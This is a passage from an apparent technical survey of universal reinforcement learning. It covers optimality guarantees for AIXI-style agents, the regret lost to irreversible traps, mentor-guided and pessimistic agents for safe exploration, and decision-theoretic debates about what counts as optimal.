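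Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq's value gap tends to zero with probability 1 if its horizon stays bounded and its prior has finite entropy. To ensure finite entropy, they use weights proportional to 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)) for some ε > 0, which fall slightly faster than the standard ones.

1. A prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn. If the probability of some expedition stayed above a fixed level, Inq would complete it again and again and keep gaining information without limit. So the probability of every expedition tends to zero, as does the total probability of exploring.
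2. These probabilities depend on the expected information gain, so the gain from even the most informative expedition tends to zero.
3. If no plan of m steps can teach the agent much, and the truth keeps a positive weight, then the mixture's forecasts must be nearly right for every plan of m steps.
4. With a bounded horizon, some fixed m covers nearly all of the discount weight. The best plan in the mixture is therefore nearly the best plan in μ, and Inq almost always follows it.

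#### How randomness avoids the impossibility proof

As in the earlier up/down example, a random agent can keep exploring forever while its value gap tends to zero, because its value at any moment averages over its future random choices. A run that would lose 0.3 in value but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening lowers that average by 0.0003.

Thompson sampling makes a random choice once and follows the resulting policy for a whole horizon, so its value stays low while it follows a bad policy. Inq makes a new random choice at every step, so even in the middle of an expedition it will probably return to the Bayes-optimal policy, which keeps its value high.

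This makes long expeditions extremely rare. The probability of taking any given step of a three-step expedition is at most 1/36, so Inq completes one from a given starting point with probability at most 1 in 46,656. For a ten-step expedition, the limit is about 1 in 10³⁰.

Cohen and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. Inq is also incomputable. They explain that no computable policy, even one that uses random numbers, can be strongly optimal in this class, but that Inq becomes computable for many smaller classes, including finite ones.

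### Learning values instead of planning

The agents so far all search through possible plans, as AIXI does. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced most of this search with learning. Their 2023 agent, Self-AIXI, has the usual mixture ξ over environments and a second mixture ζ over policies, which predicts its own actions. It chooses

aₜ = arg max_a Q(ζ, ξ | h, a)

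where Q is the value in ξ of taking action a now and then behaving as ζ predicts. The chosen action is at least as good as the predicted behaviour. As ζ learns from these actions, its predictions improve, which makes the next choice better as well.

Under certain assumptions, the expected difference between the best value in ξ and Self-AIXI's value in ξ tends to zero. Self-AIXI therefore approaches AIXI rather than the informed agent. In the lever example, it can settle on the safe lever, as AIXI does.

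One assumption is that the class of policies contains Self-AIXI itself. Another is that the agent is what Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy", which limits how much worse its position can become after an action it would not normally take. Roughly, the expected shortfall after the worst such action must be less than 1/γ times the shortfall after its usual action, so for γ = 0.9 it can be at most about 11% larger. Catt and colleagues only conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies this condition.

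Kim and Lee consider such assumptions unjustified. They modify Self-AIXI to take a random action with a fixed probability τ at every step. They prove, without assuming the off-policy condition, that the gap between this version and the informed agent eventually stays below some ε that depends on τ.

#### AIQI

In February 2026, Kim and Lee also introduced AIQI, the first *model-free* agent with such a guarantee in general environments. A model-free agent does not predict what its environment will do. AIQI predicts only how much reward will follow each possible action, given the history:

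1. For each action, predict the total discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded to one of M levels.
2. With probability 1 − τ, take the action with the highest predicted reward.
3. With probability τ, take a random action.

The agent cannot learn from a prediction of the reward over H steps until those steps have passed. AIQI therefore rotates through N separate predictors, using each one every Nth step. With N ≥ H, the reward a predictor needs to learn from is known by its next turn.

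For any ε > 0, suitable settings ensure that AIQI's value gap eventually stays at or below ε with probability 1. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the theorem requires

| Setting | Sufficient value |
|---|---|
| Probability of a random action, τ | At most 0.001 |
| Levels of predicted reward, M | At least 1,000 |
| Steps of reward predicted, H | 66 |
| Number of predictors, N | At least 104 |

The random actions never stop, so a gap of up to ε can remain. They also give every sequence of actions a positive probability, but with two actions and τ = 0.001, a given ten-step sequence may have a probability as low as 10⁻³³. The theorem gives no time by which the gap becomes small.

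The main assumption, called a *grain of truth*, is that the predictors give positive weight to the correct forecast of AIQI's rewards. This is circular because the rewards depend on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on the predictors. Kim and Lee resolve the circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it.

AIQI also lacks one of AIXI's strengths. If some policy can do well from the histories that another agent produces, AIXI can too. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this situation, because it learns how much reward followed each action under the other agent's policy instead of its own.

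### The guarantees side by side

All of these results assume that the true environment is in the class, or at least that the agent's mixture gives it positive weight.

| Agent | Guarantee | Environment class | Main further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | Average value gap tends to zero with probability 1 (weak) | Any countable class | Horizon grows more slowly than age; thresholds fall slowly |
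| Thompson sampling | Expected value gap tends to zero (in mean) | Any countable class | Discount weights have a finite sum |
| Optimistic agent | Value gap tends to zero; errors at most proportional to N | N deterministic environments | Geometric discounting |
| Optimistic AIXI | Value gap tends to zero with probability 1 | Environments that all its mixtures dominate | At least one mixture is optimistic at every late step |
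| Inq | Value gap tends to zero with probability 1 (strong) | Any countable class | Bounded horizon; finite-entropy prior |
| Self-AIXI | Expected shortfall from AIXI, measured in ξ, tends to zero | Any countable class | Policy class contains the agent; "sensible off-policy" |
| Self-AIXI with random actions | Value gap eventually at most ε with probability 1 | Any countable class | Policy class contains the agent; ε depends on τ |
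| AIQI | Value gap eventually at most ε with probability 1 | Any class with a grain of truth | Geometric discounting, or weights that fall faster |

### What the guarantees cost

The Bayes-optimal agent already has the highest possible average reward under its prior. An agent that takes an action with a lower value in the mixture must therefore earn less on that average. This is the price of the extra exploration, and the levers show its size:

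| Agent | Value in the good world | Value in the bad world | Average under the prior | Final value gap in the good world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.54 | 0.586 | 0 |
| Thompson sampling (29 steps per draw) | 0.642 | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0 |

The two exploring agents do better in the good world, but the prior gives that world a weight of only 0.1. Under that prior, the Bayes-optimal agent is right not to explore.

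Exploration can lose much more reward when there are many options. Leike and colleagues consider n + 1 levers, of which the first always gives a reward of 1 − ε. One of the others gives 1 and the rest give nothing. If ε is small enough, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first lever and loses εn over n steps. Thompson sampling tests the other levers one after another and loses about n/2, even if it pulls each wrong lever only once. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the Bayes-optimal agent loses 10 and Thompson sampling loses about 500.

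A suitable prior can make the loss from exploration as small as one likes. If the class contains the mixture ξ, the prior can give ξ a weight of 0.99. Thompson sampling then draws ξ 99% of the time, and when it does, it acts like the Bayes-optimal agent. In the lever example, this raises its average under the prior from 0.550 to 0.5995. But it now draws the good world with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, so the first trial comes after about 29,000 steps on average instead of 261.

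The loss under the prior is also limited in time. Kim and Lee prove that if an agent's value gap eventually stays within ε in every environment of a class, its value in the mixture also comes within ε of the best possible from the history it has reached. Even the Bayes-optimal agent, taking over from that history, could then expect to gain at most ε.

### Early tests in gridworlds

Aslanides and colleagues published the first experiments with several of these agents in 2017. Most used a 10 × 10 maze of tiles, where the agent could see only whether each of the four neighbouring tiles was a wall. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75. The agent lost 1 for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. In the main model, the agent knew the layout but not the location of the dispenser, and started with equal weights on all locations.

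Each result is an average over 50 runs with γ = 0.99. The agents could not plan exactly, so they estimated values from 600 simulated futures of only six steps each.

Thompson sampling performed worse than the Bayes-optimal agent. *AIXIjs*, which describes the same software, reports that the Thompson sampling agent did not find the dispenser before step 50 in any of its 50 runs. It would draw one possible location, walk there and wait, even though it would have learned more by moving on. If the location was more than six steps away, its planner found no reward to aim for. It still did better than Q-learning (a standard model-free method) with random exploration. The gap to the Bayes-optimal agent also narrowed when both agents had a planning horizon of ten steps and 100 milliseconds per action, because planning with one environment is faster than with a mixture.

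The Bayes-optimal agent effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps, and in one example on a 20 × 20 grid it settled for a poor dispenser without finding a better one. An agent that sought only information explored more than 90% of a maze in 440 steps but walked past the dispenser. Agents that sought improbable percepts rather than information got stuck watching a source of random noise.

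Cohen and colleagues later used the same software to test Inq, again with 50 runs and a planning horizon of six. On the 10 × 10 grid, Inq performed about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20 × 20 grid, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling, which often acted at random because the dispenser location it sampled was too far away.

The effective horizon for γ = 0.99 is hundreds of steps, so a planner that looks only six steps ahead is far from the agents in the theorems. The experiments compare only the early behaviour of rough approximations and therefore cannot test what happens in the limit.

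## What if a mistake cannot be undone?

The exploring agents' guarantees all concern the value gap, and no such guarantee limits how much reward an agent permanently loses along the way. The value gap can be zero even when regret is huge, as it is for the commuter stuck with a permanent bus pass.

### A lever that can end all reward

Suppose the safe lever still gives 0.6 per pull, and the unknown lever still gives 1 per pull in the good world. In the bad world, the first pull of the unknown lever now ends all reward, so the agent gets 0 whatever it does afterwards. The two worlds are equally likely, and the agent has m pulls.

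As before, the informed agent earns 0.8m on average. An agent that first tries the unknown lever on pull k earns 0.6 on each of the k − 1 earlier pulls and expects 0.5 on every pull from then on. For every k, the total is less than the 0.6m it would earn by never trying that lever, so the Bayes-optimal agent never tries it. Its expected regret is therefore 0.8m − 0.6m = 0.2m for any m.

| Policy | Regret in the good world | Regret in the bad world | Expected regret | Value gap from pull 2, good world | Value gap from pull 2, bad world |
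|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pull the unknown lever | 0.4m | 0 | 0.2m | 0.4 | 0 |
| Pull it at once | 0 | 0.6m | 0.3m | 0 | 0 |

When the agent could go back to the safe lever, a long enough life justified a trial even if the good world was very unlikely. When it cannot go back, a longer life raises the possible loss as fast as the possible gain, so the agent should pull the unknown lever only if the good world has a probability above 0.6, for every m. The same threshold applies under discounting, for every γ.

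Randomising doesn't remove the problem either. The lowest worst-case regret any policy can guarantee is 0.24m, the single-pull figure multiplied by the number of pulls.

The agent that pulls the lever at once does better by the standard of asymptotic optimality than the Bayes-optimal agent, because its value gap is zero in both worlds from the second pull on. In the bad world the gap is zero only because nothing the agent does matters any more. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, consider such standards unsuitable when some errors can't be repaired. For example, a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

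### When recovery is possible

Leike and colleagues identify a condition under which a vanishing value gap does keep regret small. Let V*(h) be the informed agent's value from history h. An environment is *recoverable* if

max over π of | E[V*(hₜ) under the informed agent] − E[V*(hₜ) under π] | → 0 as t → ∞

Here hₜ is the history just before step t. The condition compares an agent that has behaved optimally from the start with one that has behaved as badly as possible for t − 1 steps. If both act optimally from step t on, their expected values must become almost equal as t grows.

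The original two levers are recoverable because past pulls never affect a lever's reward. The new bad world is not recoverable, because the best possible value is 0 for an agent that has pulled the unknown lever and 0.6 for one that hasn't, and this difference never shrinks.

The discount weights must also meet three conditions:

- Every step has a positive weight. Otherwise the agent could lose reward on the steps it ignores.
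- The weights never rise from one step to the next. If they kept swinging between high and low, the agent could take large losses on the low-weight steps.
- The effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. If it grew in proportion to age, the agent might again and again spend a fixed share of its life exploring.

Leike and colleagues prove that if these conditions hold, the environment is recoverable, and the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, then the agent's regret grows more slowly than time. They prove this by comparing the agent with an arbitrary rival.

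1. By recoverability, the histories of the agent and the rival offer almost the same best value at any late step, on average.
2. By asymptotic optimality in mean, the agent achieves almost all of the best value available from its own history. The rival cannot achieve more than the best value available from its history.
3. Let dₖ be the rival's expected reward at step k minus the agent's. Steps 1 and 2 imply that, from some step t₀ on, the discounted average of all future dₖ is below ε.
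4. This has to become a statement about undiscounted reward. Adding up such averages from many starting points gives

   d₁ + … + dₘ ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) · Hₘ(ε)

The first term covers everything before t₀, the second allows a loss of ε per step after that, and the third covers roughly the last effective horizon.

For t₀ = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound after m = 1,000,000 steps is 10,000 + 9,900 + 45 = 19,945, or about 2% of m. As m grows, the bound's share of m falls towards ε, which can be arbitrarily small. The theorem gives no rate, because t₀ is unknown.

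Geometric discounting meets all three conditions but makes recoverability hard to satisfy. Suppose every mistake takes ten steps to repair, during which the agent earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, those ten steps carry 65% of the remaining weight whatever the agent's age, so the environment is not recoverable. Leike and colleagues suggest giving step t the weight e^(−√t)/√t, which makes the horizon grow, but more slowly than the agent's age. The ten steps then carry 39% of the remaining weight at step 100 and 0.5% at step one million.

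Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so the theorem applies to it in every recoverable environment of its class. AIXI generally lacks this optimality. Without recoverability, even the informed agent can have a large regret if it discounts future rewards. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and nothing afterwards, while another gives 0.6 at every step. With γ = 0.3, the first action has a value of 0.7 and the second 0.6. The agent takes the first and forfeits 0.6 on every later step.

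### Curiosity and destruction

An agent that must do well in every computable environment cannot assume it can recover from its mistakes, and it has no reason to avoid traps. Leike and colleagues point out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because any of them might hide a large reward.

Cohen and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and its value in the true environment does not keep coming arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. They call the second condition the No Heaven Assumption.

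An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed computable plan of k steps would cause the event with probability at least some ε > 0. As an earlier section explained, an agent that meets the two premises must carry out every such plan infinitely often. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of causing the event, the chance of avoiding it through 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 22,000, and the chance of avoiding it over infinitely many attempts is zero.

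The paper's title refers to the event "the agent gets destroyed". If this event becomes inaccessible, the agent can no longer find any plan with a fixed chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, since a capable agent in the real world normally has many ways to destroy itself. They deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined, so it could mean, for instance, that all later rewards are 0 or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything. For weakly optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker result, that either the event happens or the opportunities for it stop making up a fixed share of the agent's time.

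The bad world with the deadly lever satisfies the No Heaven Assumption, because no policy there has a value above 0.6. A strongly optimal agent therefore eventually pulls the lever. Thompson sampling pulls it the first time it draws the good world, and it has a 50% chance of doing so at every draw.

The theorem does not specify when the agent will be destroyed. It also does not cover agents designed for a smaller class of environments, or AIXI, which may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues now consider this reasonable, since AIXI may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He never tried it, although it bothered him that he might be missing out on something huge.

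### Letting a mentor explore

To have good reason to avoid the deadly lever, an agent needs evidence about it from a source other than pulling it. Cohen and colleagues compare this with childhood, when parents let children risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor choose the action. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to gain more information from watching the mentor. When it keeps control, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

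Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and its probability of handing over control to the mentor tends to zero. Both results hold with probability 1 if Mentee's horizon is bounded and its priors have finite entropy and give positive weight to the truth about the environment and the mentor.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 0.2 probability of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor, with the mentor choosing about 7% of Mentee's actions. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee has no general guarantee of safety, though, because its own Bayes-optimal actions can still lead to disaster if its beliefs are wrong.

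*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this weakness with a pessimistic agent. The agent collects environments, starting with the most probable, until their combined weight exceeds β, then picks the policy with the best worst-case value among them. It asks the mentor to act when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this worst case, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

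The safety argument uses a twin of the true environment, much like the twins in the dogmatic prior. For any event E, the twin behaves exactly like μ until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No data can distinguish the two while E has not happened, so the twin's weight remains a fixed fraction c of the weight of μ. If β is high enough to keep the twin on the agent's list, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent, acting on its own, ever causes E for the first time is at most

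(1 − β) / (c · w(μ))

For w(μ) = 0.01 and c = 0.001, reducing this to 1% requires β = 0.9999999. If the mentor acts alone at first and the data raise the weight of μ to 0.5, β = 0.999995 is enough.

The designers do not have to describe E, or even think of it, if the agent's class of environments is rich enough to include the twin. The proof also assumes that true rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The agent's pessimism keeps it away from the deadly lever, while the mentor sets a minimum for its long-run performance. The designers still have to trust the mentor not to cause the catastrophe, because the bound does not cover steps on which the mentor acts. If the mentor always pulls the safe lever, the agent may do the same forever, and in the good world it loses 0.4 at every step.

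### An advisor who sometimes acts optimally

An agent can approach the informed agent's reward under a stronger assumption about its advisor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and that in every state it takes an optimal action with probability above some ε. The agent knows that one of N hypotheses is true. Each hypothesis describes a finite Markov decision process and the advisor's behaviour in it.

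Kosoy's agent uses a variant of Thompson sampling and discards hypotheses that become too improbable. Before it takes an action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe. Otherwise, the agent delegates the step to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does.

A simplified version with the two levers shows why this works. Suppose the advisor pulls the unknown lever with probability 0.1 in the good world and never in the bad one. The agent delegates to the advisor at first. If the advisor pulls the unknown lever, the agent uses that lever from then on. If the advisor makes 44 safe pulls in a row, the weight of the good world falls below 1% and the agent gives up on the unknown lever. Over 1,000 pulls, the agent loses nothing in the bad world and about 7.3 on average in the good one. Its expected regret is about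 3.6, compared with 200 without the advisor.

Let H = 1/(1 − γ). Kosoy proves that the agent's total discounted regret is at most of order H^(3/4), and that the number of delegations is typically of order H^(1/4). For H = 10,000, these expressions equal 1,000 and 10. But the constants multiplying them grow with N, the number of hypotheses, at least as fast as N^(3/2), which is more than 31,000 for a thousand hypotheses. The algorithm also has to know γ in advance.

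### Situations that never repeat

With finitely many states, an agent that lives long enough can ask for help in every one of them, but in the real world it rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore assumes *local generalisation*, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as good in a similar one. If the agent is in situation x but takes the action the mentor would take in x′, its payoff differs from what the mentor's action for x would earn by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

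The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of all payoffs. A small average risk is not enough, because an agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of getting through them all.

Local generalisation alone is provably not sufficient to avoid catastrophe. In the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. But if the mentor's policy also comes from a class that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes, there is an algorithm that makes both the agent's additional risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks for help tend to zero.

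The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that also have to earn reward, in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and irreversible actions. Both the regret compared with the mentor and the number of questions grow more slowly than the lifetime T. The bound on regret is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 3% of T in one dimension and 32% in five.

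### Abstaining without a mentor

A mentor may be unavailable or too expensive. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can do nothing instead. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the loss can be arbitrarily large.

Three assumptions replace the mentor: abstaining is always safe, the existing policy gives a positive reward in one known situation, and the policy's reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from one situation to another. The agent therefore knows that committing cannot be disastrous when it is close enough to the known situation.

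The algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the familiar situation and always abstains outside it. It divides the ball into small cubes and commits in each cube until it observes that committing there loses reward. For a million rounds the radius is 13.8, so with L = 1 a single mistake inside the ball reduces the reward by at most about 14.

If the situations come independently from one fixed distribution, regret grows more slowly than T. The bound has two terms, of order

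T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) and T · P(distance ≥ ln T)

The second term accounts for opportunities the agent misses by abstaining in situations far from those it knows. The first term is useful only over long lifetimes, because an agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T. Even in one dimension, ignoring constants, the first term falls below T only after more than ten million rounds.

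Liaw and Plaut also show that caution is necessary when the average distance from the familiar situation is infinite, because an agent that always commits in the first round can then have infinite expected regret. Caution fails when every situation lies at distance T, because the agent has nowhere safe to learn, and no algorithm can guarantee that its regret grows more slowly than T.

The model contains no permanent traps. A loss of 1,000 in one round ruins a lifetime of 1,000 rounds, but a long enough lifetime makes up for it. An agent facing the deadly lever could pull the safe one instead, but it would learn nothing about the other lever, so its expected regret would still be 0.2m.

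### Planning for the worst case

The remaining approach, *Infra-Bayesianism*, separates uncertainty that an agent can express as probabilities from Knightian uncertainty, where it has no grounds for assigning them. The agent averages over the first kind and assumes the worst about the second. If it treats whether it is in the good or bad world as Knightian uncertainty, the deadly lever has a worst-case value of 0 and the safe lever 0.6, so the agent always pulls the safe lever.

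*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested an infra-Bayesian agent on two levers that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, in unknown order. In safe worlds, the agent only has to learn which lever is better. In risky worlds, each pull of the 0.7 lever also has a small chance of giving −1,000. The reported regrets correspond to a 1% chance and 100 pulls per run.

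The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for the order of the levers and worst-case reasoning for whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents gave risky worlds a prior probability of 99% or 1%, and either maximised expected reward (the "greedy" agents) or used Thompson sampling.

| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior on risky worlds | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
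|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

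With an accurate prior, the greedy Bayesian agent did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one in mostly risky worlds. The infra-Bayesian agent's worst-case reasoning gave it an advantage only when the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong.

In mostly safe worlds, the same caution raised the median regret from 0.4 to 39.6. Each pull of the worse lever adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent pulled it about 99 times out of 100. The agent learned which lever gave more reward and then avoided it, because that lever would be the dangerous one in a risky world.

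The value of caution depends on how common risky worlds are. Over 100 pulls, always using the higher-reward lever loses 960 on average in a risky world, and always avoiding it loses 40 in a safe one. Avoiding it is therefore better on average only if more than 4% of worlds are risky. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need an estimate of this share, but its designers have to include risky worlds among the possibilities it considers.

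The −1,000 in this experiment is a large loss rather than a trap, since both levers keep working afterwards. With the lever that can end all reward, the expected regret from ignoring the odds grows with the agent's lifetime, m. If the good world has a probability of 0.99, the worst-case agent still never pulls the unknown lever, and its expected regret is 0.396m. The Bayes-optimal agent pulls it at once. Its expected regret is 0.006m, and it has a 1% chance of losing all later reward.

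## Is an agent that loses through ignorance still optimal?

If the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the deadly lever and is in the bad world, it loses everything, even though no other choice had a higher expected reward under its beliefs. Whether its choice was optimal depends on whether we judge it by the agent's beliefs or by the world the agent is in.

### Optimal by construction

Hutter suggested in 2003 that AIXI could count as optimal by construction, like the standard solution to bandit problems. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between levers with unknown chances of paying out. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior over those chances, often a uniform one, and maximises its expected total reward. John Gittins found the exact solution for discounted rewards. Each lever's index is the sure reward per step that would make the agent indifferent between taking that reward forever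 and trying the lever first. The agent always pulls the lever with the highest index.

For the unknown lever, with a weight of 0.1 on the good world and γ = 0.9, the index λ satisfies

λ = 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.9 · λ

so λ is about 0.526. The safe lever gives 0.6, so the agent never tries the unknown one. Gittins's solution counts as optimal even though this agent loses 0.4 at every step in the good world.

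AIXI does the same with a much larger class of possibilities and the weights 2^(−K(ν)) in place of a uniform prior. On this view, theorems that compare AIXI with the informed agent measure how much harder it is to act when μ is unknown, and they neither prove nor refute AIXI's optimality. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, calls this view the "easy way out" and adds that the questions about the gap remain significant. He considers the main difficulty to be finding a notion of optimality that is strong enough but that some agent can still satisfy.

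In *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026), Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, likewise define AIXI's optimality by its average reward under the universal prior, not by its reward in each environment. They mention the criticism that this average may not be the relevant measure for AI systems in our world, but add that narrowing the class of worlds would require further strong assumptions.

Moral philosophers draw a similar distinction between what is best on one's evidence and what is best given the facts. In Frank Jackson's 1991 example, a doctor treats a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient and the other will kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. Jackson concludes that she should prescribe A, although she knows that it is not the best drug. If relief is certain and worth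 0.9, a cure 1 and death 0, drug A has a value of 0.9 and each of the others an expected value of 0.5. A doctor who knew the facts would achieve 1, so prescribing A has a regret of 0.1 whichever drug is the cure. This supports Hutter's view, since the right decision is certain to do worse than the informed one. But the doctor's even odds come from her evidence, while AIXI's odds also depend on the choice of universal machine. An agent with a dogmatic prior may therefore act optimally on beliefs that are not a reasonable response to its evidence.

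### A guarantee that does not depend on the prior

Sunehag and Hutter object that a Bayesian agent's policy is optimal by definition in the mixture of environments its designer chose, but its value in the true environment may be much lower. They want a guarantee that holds whichever environment in the class is the true one.

Because of cases like HeavenHell, such a guarantee has to cover something weaker than total reward, such as the value gap. An agent could meet this weaker standard by destroying itself, as with the deadly lever. Sunehag and Hutter therefore require an agent to choose rationally as well as make few errors.

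### Axioms for a rational optimist

Sunehag and Hutter define rational choice through bets, where a bet assigns a gain or loss to each possible outcome. A strictly rational agent satisfies four axioms:

1. It is willing to accept or to reject every bet, and may be willing to do either.
2. It is willing to accept a bet exactly when it is willing to reject the opposite bet, in which gains and losses trade places.
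3. If it accepts two bets, it also accepts any sum of positive multiples of them.
4. It always accepts a bet that is certain to win.

They prove that such an agent behaves as if it had a single set of probabilities for the outcomes, accepting bets with a positive expected gain and rejecting those with a negative one. A policy is also a bet, whose outcomes are whole histories, so a strictly rational agent chooses its policy as a Bayes-optimal agent does.

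The axioms for a rational optimist restrict what the agent rejects. It either accepts or rejects each bet, never both. If it rejects a bet, it accepts the opposite one. If it rejects two bets, it also rejects any sum of positive multiples of them, and it always rejects a certain loss. Such an agent behaves as if it had several probability distributions and accepts a bet if the expected gain is positive under at least one of them.

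Suppose one set gives the good world a probability of 0.1 and the other gives it 0.9.

| Bet | Gain in the good world | Gain in the bad world | Expected gain at 0.1 | Expected gain at 0.9 | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | 1 | −5 | −4.4 | 0.4 | Accepts |
| Second bet | −5 | 1 | 0.4 | −4.4 | Accepts |
| Both together | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | Rejects |

The optimist accepts each bet separately, although the two together are certain to lose 4. Classical decision theory treats this as a sign of irrationality. Sunehag and Hutter reply that an agent can learn from a bet, and that it does not accept several bets at once. The second reply is weaker if the agent can take the bets one after the other and learns nothing in between.

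They recommend the strict axioms for an agent that can plan its whole life, and the looser ones for an agent that cannot. An agent that plans only the current game has no reason to experiment for the benefit of the next thousand games, but optimism makes it explore anyway.

The looser axioms still leave the designer to choose the sets of probabilities. With the two sets above, the optimist pulls the deadly lever because that lever's most favourable estimate is 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the safe lever. Sunehag and Hutter point out that swapping acceptance and rejection in the axioms gives a rational pessimist, which never pulls this lever. They also suggest that an agent could first rule out every action that leads to disaster in some environment and then choose optimistically among the rest. In HeavenHell this rules out both actions, so the agent would have to reconsider them.

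### Losses with other causes

The informed agent knows μ and also has unlimited computing power. A real agent can therefore fall short of it for reasons other than ignorance.

Hutter observes that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature. A chess program has the rules built in, so it falls short of perfect play only because it cannot search far enough. AIXI has unlimited computation and loses only because it does not know the environment.

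Practical agents have both problems. Sunehag and Hutter give the example of MC-AIXI-CTW, a computable version of AIXI that learned Pac-Man. With a discount factor of 0.99999, it would need to plan about 100,000 steps ahead, but it searches only to the end of the current game. Its designers added random moves to make it explore enough.

An agent can also lose because the true environment is outside the class it considers. Suppose the commuter watches the train from a window, and it is on time exactly every second day. The commuter considers only the two original environments, in which the train is on time with probability 0.9 or 0.3 each day. A punctual day followed by a late one has probability 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09 in the first environment and 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.21 in the second. So the odds in favour of the bad train grow by a factor of 7/3 every two days.

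The commuter becomes almost certain that the train is bad and takes the bus every day, earning an average reward of 0.6. Someone who knew the pattern would take the train on its punctual days and the bus on the others, earning an average of 0.8. The loss of 0.2 per day never shrinks, and more data only strengthen the mistaken belief.

AIXI would learn this pattern from the window, because a short program can compute it. But its class of environments does not include worlds that contain AIXI itself.

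### The grain-of-truth problem

No program can compute AIXI's actions, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is generally not computable. For the same reason, AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating the player.

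An agent's prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive weight to the true environment, including the policies of any other agents in it. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayes-optimal agents with a grain of truth approach a Nash equilibrium in infinitely repeated games whose rules they know. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own policy.

Finding a large class of policies that gives every agent a grain of truth is hard. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents either cooperate or defect. An agent always gets a higher reward in that round by defecting, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect.

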